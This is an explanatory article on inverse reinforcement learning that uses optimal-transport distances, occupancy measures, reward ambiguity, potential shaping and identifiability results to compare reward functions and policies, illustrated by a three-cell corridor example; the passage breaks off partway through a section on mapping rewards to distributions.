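# Optimal-transport distances for comparing reward functions and policies in inverse reinforcement learning

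## What are inverse reinforcement learning and optimal transport?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an expert's goals from its behavior, where the expert is the person or system being observed. The answer is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action. Optimal transport is a much older branch of mathematics that measures how far apart two probability distributions are by the least work needed to move one onto the other. Gaspard Monge posed its founding problem in the late eighteenth century, and Leonid Kantorovich gave it its modern form in the twentieth.

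A weakness of inverse reinforcement learning is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, including some that have little in common. To judge how serious this is, we need to measure how far apart two reward functions are, or how far apart the behaviours they lead to are. Optimal-transport distances are one possible way to do this.

### Decision processes and returns

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution p₀ over starting states, and a transition rule P(s' | s, a) giving the probability of landing in state s' after action a in state s. It also has a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the path that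 led there. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards,

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

and the agent looks for a policy whose expected return, J(π), is as high as possible.

The running example is a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. At each step the agent can move one cell left or right, or stay where it is. It starts in cell 1, and the discount factor γ is 1/2. The expert moves right twice and then stays in cell 3 forever.

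The occupancy measure records where a policy spends its discounted time:

ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares sum to one, so the occupancy measure is a probability distribution. In their survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) call it the policy's statistical "footprint". In the corridor, the expert is in cell 1 at time 0, which has weight 1, and in cell 2 at time 1, which has weight 1/2. It then stays in cell 3, with weights 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2. Multiplying by 1 − γ = 1/2 gives shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for cells 1, 2 and 3.

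The footprint doesn't record the order of events, but it does determine the policy in every state the agent visits: dividing ρ_π(s, a) by the total share of state s gives π(a | s). Only some distributions are possible footprints, because the share of each state s must equal the starting distribution's contribution, (1 − γ)p₀(s), plus γ times the total share of the state-action pairs that lead to s, each weighted by its probability of doing so. In the corridor, the first step alone accounts for half of the total, so every policy spends at least half of its discounted time in cell 1.

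Occupancy measures matter here because of one identity. Write the expected return as a sum over times, states and actions, and then carry out the sum over times first:

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a) = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ ρ_π(s, a) R(s, a)

The last sum is the inner product of the reward and the occupancy measure, which is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. If the reward is 1 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere, the expert's inner product is 1/4, and dividing by 1/2 gives an expected return of 1/2. Adding the discounted rewards directly, 1/4 + 1/8 + …, gives the same number. So two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under every possible reward, and a reward affects the comparison of policies only through this linear sum.

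### The inverse problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy π given a reward function R, whereas inverse reinforcement learning looks for R given the expert's behaviour and an environment without a reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell treated both the case where the learner knows the expert's whole policy and the more realistic case where it has only a finite set of recorded trajectories.

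The learner has to assume something about how the expert's policy depends on the expert's reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls this assumption the model of behaviour. The simplest such assumption is that the expert is optimal, meaning no other policy has a higher expected return.

In the corridor, suppose reward A gives 1 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere, while reward B gives 0, 1 and 2 in cells 1, 2 and 3. Under either reward, the best plan from any cell is to move right and stay in cell 3. The expert does this, so watching an optimal expert cannot distinguish A from B. But the two rewards can lead to different behavior if the environment changes. If someone closes cell 3, an agent with reward B should go to cell 2 and stay there, while an agent with reward A has no reason to move.

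Different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and more data does not remove this reward ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any expert's behaviour.

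Real experts are not optimal, and the most widely used model of behaviour takes this into account. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that an expert prefers better plans to worse ones without always choosing the best. In its present form, the maximum-entropy model is

π_E(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ )

Here Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state, and V(s) is λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), a softened maximum of Q over actions. The positive number λ sets how noisy the expert's choices are. If one of two actions has a Q higher by 1, the expert takes it 73% of the time when λ is 1 and practically always when λ is 0.1. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, equivalently describe the expert as maximising return plus a bonus for randomness,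 which allows poor choices to be explained as random mistakes.

When the outcome of each action is certain and there is no discounting, the probability of a whole path is proportional to exp(return/λ), so paths with equal returns are equally likely. Ziebart and colleagues consider three equally good routes to a destination, two of which share their first turn. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that applies the exponential to the value of the best continuation, instead of the softened value, gives one half to the route that stands alone and one quarter to each of the others, even though all three have the same return. Gleave and Toyer explain that the path formula fails when outcomes are random, because it favours gambles on lucky transitions. The step-by-step version does not have that problem.

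Ziebart's group tested the idea on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They modelled the road network as a decision process with over 300,000 states and learned how much drivers dislike particular kinds of road and turn. On trips held back from training, the most likely route under their model matched an average of 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route.

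A noisy expert reveals more about its reward than an optimal one. The zero reward no longer explains every behaviour, because it predicts uniformly random choices, and rewards A and B predict different rates of mistakes. But different rewards can still produce the same behaviour. For example, adding 5 to the reward in every cell of the corridor raises each Q and each V by 5/(1 − γ) = 10, so Q − V and the expert's behaviour stay the same. Lazzati and Metelli consider three models of behaviour, including the optimal and maximum-entropy models, and none of them determines a unique reward.

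### Moving one distribution onto another

Optimal transport starts from a picture of two heaps of sand with the same total mass but different shapes. Someone has to shovel the first into the shape of the second, and the effort depends on how much sand moves and how far. For W_1, the simplest of the distances that come out of this, the cost is the sum of mass times distance moved, hence the other common name, the ["earth-mover's distance"](#) 

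which *Comparing probability distributions* (2025) illustrates for distributions on a line.

Two ingredients make this precise. The ground metric d(x, y) is a chosen distance between individual points. A transport plan, or coupling, Γ(x, y) says how much mass goes from point x of the first distribution μ to point y of the second distribution ν. The total leaving each x must equal μ(x), and the total arriving at each y must equal ν(y). The Wasserstein distance of order p, where p is at least 1, is then

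W_p(μ, ν) = ( min over plans Γ of Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ d(x, y)ᵖ Γ(x, y) )^(1/p)

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous distributions. Monge's original version sent all the mass at a point to a single destination. Kantorovich allowed it to split, and without that freedom many problems have no solution: a heap at one point can never become two heaps.

The corridor example is small enough to work by hand. Ignoring actions, we can compare how the expert and an idle agent that never leaves cell 1 distribute their time over the cells. Neighbouring cells are a distance of 1 apart. On a line, W_1 is the total gap between the cumulative sums of the two distributions, as Peyré (2025) proves in general in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*.

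| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's share of time | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Idle agent's share of time | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert's cumulative sum | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Idle agent's cumulative sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 3/4, so W_1 = 3/4. The shortcut works because the gap at a cell is the net mass that has to cross from that cell to the next, and each crossing covers a distance of 1. The plan gives the same answer. Half of the idle agent's mass stays in cell 1, a quarter moves one cell and a quarter moves two, so the distance weighted by mass is 1/4 + 2/4 = 3/4. W_2 squares the distances, which gives the long move more weight. The squared distances, weighted by mass, add up to 1/4 + 4/4 = 5/4, so W_2 is the square root of 5/4, or about 1.12.

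W_p is a true distance because it is symmetric, is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and obeys the triangle inequality. The triangle inequality holds because chaining a plan from μ to a third distribution with a plan from there to ν gives a valid plan from μ to ν, though perhaps not the optimal one. Peyré stresses that W_p is defined relative to the ground metric d, so a different d gives a different W_p.

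There is a second way to compute W_1, and it matters a good deal for rewards. Instead of looking for the cheapest plan, look for a function f on the points that separates the two distributions as well as possible:

W_1(μ, ν) = max over f of [ Σₓ f(x)μ(x) − Σₓ f(x)ν(x) ], where |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y

The condition means that f has slope at most one. For any such f and any plan Γ, the bracket equals the sum of Γ(x, y)(f(x) − f(y)), which cannot exceed the sum of Γ(x, y)d(x, y), the cost of the plan. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, which is harder to prove, the largest value of the bracket equals the lowest cost of any plan. An f that attains this value is called a Kantorovich potential. In the corridor, f = 0, 1, 2 has slope one, and with the expert as μ it gives 1/4 + 2/4 − 0 = 3/4, which equals the lowest cost. This f has the same values as reward B.

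The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₓ μ(x) log(μ(x)/ν(x)), which many researchers would try first, compares the two distributions point by point and does not depend on where the points are. *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching* (2026) gives the example of two distributions, one with all its mass at x and the other with all its mass at y. The divergence is infinite whenever x and y differ, however close they are, while the Wasserstein distance is |x − y|, which shrinks to zero as they approach each other. In the corridor, the divergence of the expert from the idle agent is also infinite, because the expert visits cells that the idle agent never enters. The divergence of the idle agent from the expert is log 2, or about 0.69, so the order of the arguments matters.

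Such mismatches are common in this field. Zhu and colleagues point out that a learner early in training often visits states the expert never visited, which is when it most needs a usable measure of how far it is from the expert. They also acknowledge that pointwise divergences work well when the distributions overlap substantially. A drawback of optimal transport is that it requires choosing a ground metric. W_1 is measured in the units of that metric, whereas the divergence has no units, so a W_1 distance of 3/4 is hard to interpret without knowing what a distance of 1 represents.

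The Wasserstein barycentre of several distributions is the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of squared W_2 distances to them. If one distribution has all its mass in cell 1, another has all its mass in cell 3, and the two are weighted equally, their barycentre has all its mass in cell 2. Ordinary averaging would leave half the mass in cell 1 and half in cell 3.

Entropic regularisation makes optimal transport faster to compute. It adds a penalty to the transport cost, equal to ε times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the plan and the product of μ and ν. Sinkhorn iteration finds the best plan by alternately rescaling its rows and columns. The resulting plan is more spread out than the unregularised one, and the regularised cost of moving a distribution onto itself is generally not zero, so users often subtract that cost.

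### Comparing rewards and comparing behaviour

Researchers apply these tools to two different objects, one of which is the reward itself. *Understanding Reward Ambiguity Through Optimal Transport Theory in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baheri, 2023) maps each reward that explains the expert's behavior to a point in Wasserstein space, measures ambiguity as the average distance between pairs of points, and looks for a central reward among them. A reward function is not a probability distribution, because its values can be negative and need not sum to one, so researchers must first choose how to convert it into one. Zhu and colleagues note that the conclusions depend strongly on that choice.

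Optimal transport can also compare the behaviour of two policies. A policy's occupancy measure is already a distribution over states and actions, so we only need to choose a ground metric. The resulting distance compares which states the policies visit and which actions they take there.

The distance between two rewards can be positive even when the distance between their optimal behaviours is zero. Optimal agents for rewards A and B behave identically in the corridor, but they would behave differently if cell 3 were closed. Similarly, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their imitation algorithm finds a policy that performs close to the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

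Two rewards can also be almost the same as lists of numbers but lead to very different behavior. Suppose one reward is 0.01 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere, and another is 0.01 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere. An agent with the first reward walks to the far end, while an agent with the second never moves. The W_1 distance between their footprints is 3/4, the largest possible between any two policies in this corridor.

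## What does the set of rewards that explain an expert look like?

Comparing rewards entry by entry is unreliable, so it helps to draw each policy as a point and each reward as a direction.

In a finite decision process, a footprint ρ is a list of |S||A| non-negative numbers, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Write ρ(s) for the total share of state s. In symbols, the condition on each state's share is

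ρ(s) = (1 − γ)p₀(s) + γ Σ₍ₛ′,ₐ′₎ ρ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

Any list of non-negative numbers that satisfies these equations is the footprint of some policy. Because the conditions are linear, the footprints form a polytope, a shape with flat sides like a triangle or a cube, usually in many dimensions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as the set of all weighted averages of the footprints of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. The polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions because each footprint has |S||A| numbers and must satisfy one equation per state.

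The expected return is ⟨R, ρ⟩/(1 − γ), where ⟨R, ρ⟩ is the inner product, so each reward defines a linear function on the polytope. If R points up, the optimal policies correspond to the highest points of the polytope, usually a single corner but sometimes a whole edge or face.

### The cone of explaining rewards

A reward R explains an optimal expert with footprint ρ_E if no other footprint is higher:

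⟨R, ρ_E − ρ⟩ ≥ 0 for every footprint ρ

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, identify the set of rewards that explain the expert as the normal cone of the polytope at ρ_E. It is a cone because multiplying R by a positive number keeps every inequality true. It is convex because adding the inequalities for two rewards gives the inequality for their sum, so the average of two explanations is also an explanation. The zero reward belongs to the set because it turns every inequality into 0 ≥ 0. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) proves that these rewards form a closed convex cone in continuous spaces too.

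The cone also contains every potential-shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), for any function Φ of states. To see why, take the inner product of such a term with a footprint:

Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ ρ(s, a) [ γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s) ]

In the first part, the number multiplying Φ(s′) is γ times the footprint flowing into s′. By the flow equation this is ρ(s′) − (1 − γ)p₀(s′). The whole sum is therefore

Σₛ Φ(s)[ρ(s) − (1 − γ)p₀(s)] − Σₛ Φ(s)ρ(s) = −(1 − γ)E[Φ(s₀)]

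where s₀ is the starting state. The policy has dropped out. Shaping raises or lowers the whole polytope by the same amount, so it cannot change which point is highest.

In the corridor, let Φ be 0, 0 and 4 in cells 1, 2 and 3. With γ = 1/2, the shaping term is 2 for stepping from cell 2 into cell 3 and −2 for each step spent staying in cell 3. The expert receives 2 at time 1, which is 1 after discounting, and −2 at every step from time 2 onward, which adds up to −1 after discounting. The total is 0, the same as for an agent that never leaves cell 1.

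Shaping is only part of the cone. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that every explaining reward has the form

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′) − G(s, a)

Here V is any function of states, and the two terms containing it form a shaping term with Φ = −V. G is never negative and is zero for every action the expert takes. When V is the expert's value function, G(s, a) is the return lost by taking action a once in state s and then following the expert's policy. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) uses the same decomposition for problems with a fixed number of steps.

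Rewards A and B from the corridor (1 in cell 3 only, and 0, 1, 2) both fit this form, with different values of G:

| Mistake | G under reward A | G under reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in cell 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Staying in cell 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Moving left from cell 2 | 3/4 | 5/4 |
| Moving left from cell 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Since shaping cancels, a policy's total loss relative to the expert is Σ ρ(s, a)G(s, a)/(1 − γ). G therefore contains everything about the reward that affects how policies compare. But watching an optimal expert shows only that the values of G are nonnegative, not how large they are.

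The expert's behaviour constrains the reward even less in states the expert never enters. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that rewards in these states are almost unconstrained. A learner could assign a huge reward to such a state, provided it also gave the step into that state a large enough penalty to explain why the expert stays out.

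### When two rewards rank all policies alike

Rewards A and B have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. Under A, stopping in cell 2 and never leaving cell 1 both have a return of 0. Under B, stopping in cell 2 has a return of 1, while never leaving cell 1 still has a return of 0. A stricter definition of equivalence requires two rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

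Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved exactly when this happens. Provided every state is reachable, two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if one can turn into the other through three changes:

- potential shaping;
- multiplication by a positive number;
- redistribution over next states, which changes R(s, a, s′) but keeps its average over s′ the same for each s and a.

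Redistribution only matters for rewards that depend on the next state, not for rewards of the form R(s, a). If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, raising the reward for one by 10 and lowering it for the other by 10 doesn't change any expected return. Rewards for transitions that never happen can change freely.

These changes preserve the ranking, and counting dimensions shows that no others do. If two linear functions rank all points of the polytope alike, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So after rescaling, the difference between the two rewards has the same inner product with every footprint. Rewards with this property form a space of |S||A| − |S|(|A| − 1) = |S| dimensions. Shaping terms have this property and span |S| dimensions, one for each value of Φ, so the difference must be a shaping term.

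Of the |S||A| dimensions of a reward R(s, a), |S| are therefore shaping, which makes no difference, and the other |S|(|A| − 1) matter. If the corridor has three actions in every cell, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is, then three of its nine reward dimensions are shaping and six matter. Adding a constant c to every reward is shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

### One state and three actions

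The smallest interesting case has a single state and three actions. A footprint is then the probabilities of the three actions, so the polytope is a triangle with one corner per action. A reward is three numbers, r₁, r₂ and r₃. Shaping adds the same number to all three, which leaves two dimensions that matter.

Subtracting the average of the three numbers removes the shaping and puts every reward on a plane. If we also ignore scale, each reward becomes an angle on a circle. The circle divides into six sectors of 60 degrees, one for each ranking of the three actions.

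Suppose the expert always takes action 1. The rewards that explain this behaviour are those with r₁ ≥ r₂ and r₁ ≥ r₃, which cover two neighbouring sectors, or 120 degrees. Even knowing the expert's policy perfectly rules out only two thirds of the circle. The rewards (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9) both remain, and they are about 110 degrees apart. If action 1 became unavailable, an agent with the first reward would take action 2 and an agent with the second would take action 3.

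The cone gets narrower as the expert mixes more actions. An expert that mixes actions 1 and 2 is optimal only if r₁ = r₂ ≥ r₃, which leaves a single direction, up to adding a constant to all three rewards. An expert that uses all three actions is optimal only if all three rewards are equal.

An assumption about ties can rule out the zero reward. Skalse and colleagues consider an expert that gives positive probability to every optimal action. Such an expert would use all three actions under the zero reward, so seeing only action 1 implies r₁ > r₂ and r₁ > r₃. These strict inequalities remove the boundary of the cone but hardly change its width.

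### What a noisy expert reveals

A maximum-entropy expert shrinks the set much more, because it makes each mistake at a rate that depends on how much reward the mistake loses. Suppose λ = 1 and the expert takes the three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then r₁ − r₂ = log(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.51 and r₁ − r₃ = log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92, and only a constant added to all three rewards remains unknown. With λ = 2, the same probabilities would imply differences twice as large, so they determine the scale of the reward only if λ is given.

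Cao and colleagues proved the general version. For a policy that gives every action positive probability, the explaining rewards are

R(s, a) = λ log π_E(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′)

with exactly one reward for each choice of V. This is the earlier formula with −G replaced by λ log π_E, which the learner can observe. The number of unknowns falls to |S|, one value of V per state, and all of them are shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar, who published it in econometrics in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to more general state and action spaces, where the learner also cannot determine rewards on events the expert never produces.

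If the model of behaviour is right, the remaining ambiguity about the reward is harmless in the environment where the learner observed the expert. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out that the learner is then guaranteed to find a reward that ranks policies as the true reward does.

How much an expert's behavior reveals about the reward depends on the regularizer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider a one-state problem with two actions worth 0 and 2. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the expert takes the better action 88% of the time, and the learner can infer the difference in reward from that frequency. With a quadratic penalty instead, the expert always takes the better action, so the learner can lower the other action's reward without limit and still match the data.

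They also consider an entropy-regularised expert that a safety rule prevents from taking the better action more than 75% of the time. A learner unaware of the rule would infer a difference of log 3, or about 1.1, when the true difference is 2. People depart from simple models in many other ways, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think a fully accurate model of human behaviour is unrealistic except perhaps in very narrow domains.

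### Changing the environment

Shaping that doesn't affect optimal behavior in one environment can affect it in another. For example, we can add the earlier shaping term, with Φ = 0, 0, 4, to reward A in the corridor, but store the term as a reward for state-action pairs. Moving right from cell 2 then earns an extra reward of 2. In the original corridor, later losses in cell 3 cancel this reward. But if the door between cells 2 and 3 is locked, an agent in cell 2 can push against it forever and collect 2 each time, whereas under reward A alone it would gain nothing by pushing.

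Storing the shaping term as a function of the next state avoids this failure, since pushing on the door doesn't lead to cell 3. But a reward that depends on the next state can take any value on impossible transitions. No move in the corridor goes from cell 1 straight to cell 3, so the learner could assign that transition a reward of −1,000 without contradicting anything. If the floor became slippery and the jump possible, the −1,000 would affect the expected reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that, wherever the transition probabilities change, redistribution can give the learned reward any expected value in the new environment.

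Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for rewards of the form R(s, a), safe transfer requires recovering the true reward up to a constant. Under their assumptions, which include an entropy-like regularisation, all the recovered rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour under every slightly different transition rule and every safety limit if and only if each differs from the true reward by a constant. Observing the expert in a single environment with more than one state can't narrow the rewards this far unless the learner restricts the rewards it considers.

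Cao and colleagues showed that two maximum-entropy experts with the same reward R usually determine R up to a constant if they have different discount factors or face different transition rules. Each expert's policy gives a formula for R that contains that expert's unknown value function V. Setting the two formulas equal gives |S||A| equations for 2|S| unknowns, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

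The corridor is a case where changing the discount factor alone is enough. Let w and w̃ be the parts of the two value functions that the data leave open, for discount factors γ and γ̃. They must satisfy

w(s) − γw(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃w̃(s′)

for every possible move from s to s′. Staying put gives (1 − γ)w(s) = (1 − γ̃)w̃(s) in each cell. Substituting this into the equation for a move between neighbouring cells gives w(s) = w(s′) whenever γ and γ̃ differ. So w is the same in all three cells, and only a constant is left open.

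In practice the learner has to estimate the policies, and Cao and colleagues warn that the recovered reward is stable only if the system of equations is well conditioned. If the two environments are nearly identical, a small error in the estimated policies can cause a large error in the reward.

The choice of environment also affects whether a learned reward transfers. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives two small gridworlds with the same reward features but different layouts. A reward learned in one transfers to the other, but not the other way round. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that linearly independent transition matrices across environments guarantee transfer even without full identification.

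Watching more experts in the same environment helps less. Kim and colleagues study several imperfect experts, each known to fall short of the best return by at most some amount ε. Each expert adds a constraint, which can shrink the set of rewards that explain them all. But a constant reward always stays in the set because it makes all policies equally good, so Kim and colleagues need extra criteria to avoid choosing a reward like that.

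### What a distance between rewards should measure

One response to ambiguity is to estimate the whole set of rewards that explain the expert instead of choosing one, which requires a distance between sets. Metelli and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance, which is small when every reward in each set is close to some reward in the other. They measure the distance between two rewards by their largest difference in any entry. Under this distance, if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the learner correctly identifies which actions the expert takes, small errors in the estimated transition probabilities cause only small errors in the set.

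This stops being true when the learner makes some common simplifying assumptions, such as that the reward depends only on the state. In one example, the expert's action slightly favours one of two outcomes. A tiny error in the estimated probabilities makes the action seem to favour the other, so the learner concludes that the expert prefers the wrong outcome. The two sets are at least 1 apart however small the error is.

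Comparing two individual rewards entry by entry also works poorly. It can put conflicting rewards close together and equivalent ones far apart. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (100, 0, 0) are far apart but rank all policies the same way. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) propose a family of distances to replace such comparisons and set out what a good distance should do.

It should be zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike, which makes it a pseudometric, since different rewards can be at distance zero. It should also limit regret. Suppose an agent switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because π₂ is at least as good under R₂. The loss under the true reward R₁ should satisfy

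J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

for some fixed number U, where J₁ is the expected return under R₁. Dividing the loss by the range of possible returns makes it independent of the scale of R₁. Finally, there should be a matching lower bound, so that a large distance always means that some switch of this kind would be costly. Any two distances that meet both bounds agree up to constant factors.

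In the one-state example, take R₁ = (1, 0.9, 0) and R₂ = (1, 0, 0.9). Switching from action 2 to action 3 raises the return under R₂ but lowers it under R₁ by 90% of the range of possible returns. A useful distance has to put these two rewards far apart, even though both explain the expert perfectly.

All of this applies to one environment at a time. In the original corridor, reward A ranks all policies the same way with or without the shaping term, so the distance between the two versions should be zero. Locking the door makes their rankings differ, so the distance should then be greater than zero.

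## How can a reward function be treated as a probability distribution?

A Wasserstein distance between two reward functions depends on the map used to turn each one into a probability distribution. Baheri writes this map as Φ and bases theorems on it without specifying it. Zhu and colleagues point out that Baheri's measure of ambiguity changes under potential shaping unless the map already treats a reward and its shaped versions as equal.

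The table below lists five kinds of map, with separate rows for rewards and returns. The last three columns show how changes to the reward that preserve the ranking of policies affect the distribution.

| Distribution built from the reward | Keeps | Discards | Adding a constant | Multiplying by a positive number | Potential shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward as mass on state-action pairs | Every entry, up to one overall factor | The total | Changes it | Usually changes it | Changes it |
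| Reward values under a reference distribution | How often each value occurs | Where it occurs | Slides it | Stretches it | Usually changes it |
| Returns under a reference policy | How often each return occurs | Which paths earn it | Slides it | Stretches it | Slides it, if there is one starting state |
| Occupancy measure of the optimal policy | The best behaviour | How other policies rank | No change | No change | No change |
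| Maximum-entropy distribution over paths | How often the agent makes each mistake | Shaping, and rewards the agent can never reach | No change | Changes it | No change |
| Bayesian posterior over rewards | The learner's uncertainty | The data and assumptions behind it | Depends on the ground metric | Depends on the ground metric | Depends on the ground metric |

### Reward as mass

The most direct map treats the reward as a heap of sand spread over the state-action pairs. It adds a constant σ, large enough to make every entry positive, and divides by the total:

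μ_R(s, a) = (R(s, a) + σ) / Σ₍ₛ′,ₐ′₎ (R(s′, a′) + σ)

Millard and Baheri (2026), in *Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?*, use this map, with the same σ for every reward, to combine rewards that several robots have learned separately. The map loses only the total used for normalisation, since multiplying μ_R by that total and subtracting σ recovers the original reward. The parts of the reward that have no effect on behaviour therefore stay in the distribution and contribute to the distance.

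Millard and Baheri show that rewards with similar entries have similar distributions. The absolute differences between the distributions add up to at most 2/Z times those between the rewards, where Z is the smaller of the sums of the two rewards' entries. But two rewards can have similar distributions without agreeing in any respect.

Suppose a single state has three actions, placed at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. The rewards (0, 1, 2) and (10, 11, 12) differ only by a constant, so they rank all policies identically. Neither has a negative entry, so we can set σ to 0 and normalise them to (0, 1/3, 2/3) and (10/33, 11/33, 12/33). Their cumulative sums differ by 10/33 after each of the first two actions, so W_1 is 20/33, or about 0.61.

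The reward (12, 11, 10) ranks the actions in the opposite order from (10, 11, 12), but their cumulative sums differ by only 2/33 at each of the two steps. W_1 is therefore 4/33, or about 0.12, which is one fifth of the distance between the two equivalent rewards.

The reason is that a large constant drowns out the differences between actions. If we add c to every entry of (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0), the distance between the normalised versions is

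W_1 = 4 / (3 + 3c)

This is 4/3 when c is 0 and 4/33 when c is 10, and it goes to zero as c grows, because both distributions approach the uniform one. Raising σ has exactly the same effect as raising c, so a large enough σ can make any two rewards look arbitrarily similar.

One fix is to subtract each reward's own minimum instead of adding a shared constant. Then (10, 11, 12) also becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3), so its distance is zero from (0, 1, 2) and 4/3 from (12, 11, 10). With one state, this works for every reward except a constant one, where the formula divides zero by zero.

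Subtracting the minimum fails with several states, where shaping can do more than add a constant. In the corridor, reward A gives 1 in cell 3, so subtracting the minimum leaves all of its mass there. Adding the shaping term with Φ = 0, 0, 4 puts 9/24 of the mass in cell 1, 11/24 in cell 2 and only 4/24 in cell 3. If the ground metric counts only the distance between cells, the distance between the two versions of reward A is 29/24, or about 1.21. A reward given only in cell 2 is closer to reward A, at a distance of 1, even though it makes the agent stop in a different place.

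Geophysicists had the same problem when they used optimal transport to compare recorded and simulated ground vibrations, which take both positive and negative values. *Application of the Wasserstein metric to seismic signals* (2013) rejects adding a constant because it "would distort the optimal transportation map", and compares the positive and negative parts separately. *Application of Optimal Transport and the Quadratic Wasserstein Metric to Full-Waveform Inversion* (2016) adds a constant and keeps it fixed throughout. One of its arguments is that seismic data average to zero, so the normalisation hardly changes as the simulation improves.

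Both solutions are less suitable for rewards than for vibrations, because a vibration has a natural zero (no movement) and a reward doesn't. Splitting the reward (−1, 0, 1) gives a positive part at the third action and a negative part at the first, but the equivalent reward (0, 1, 2) has no negative part to compare. Transport theory for quantities that can be negative would avoid the conversion, but *Optimal Transport Based Seismic Inversion* (2020) describes such extensions as quite limited.

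### How often each value occurs

Another approach is to sample state-action pairs from a reference distribution μ and record the rewards. The share of mass that lands in a set B of numbers is

ν_R(B) = μ({(s, a) : R(s, a) is in B})

The push-forward of μ by R is the distribution of the reward R(s, a) when (s, a) is drawn from μ. Rewards can be negative, and no distance between states is needed, because the distribution is over real numbers, which can be compared by their absolute difference. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the push-forwards of μ by R and R′ is at most the average of |R(s, a) − R′(s, a)| under μ, since matching each pair's old reward to its new one is a valid transport plan.

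ν_R gives the probability of each reward value but not which actions receive it. With equal weights on the three actions, the reward functions (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0) both put a third of the mass on each of the values 0, 1 and 2, so the distance between them is zero even though they rank the actions in opposite orders. The distance between (0, 1, 2) and (10, 11, 12) is 10, although they rank the actions in the same order.

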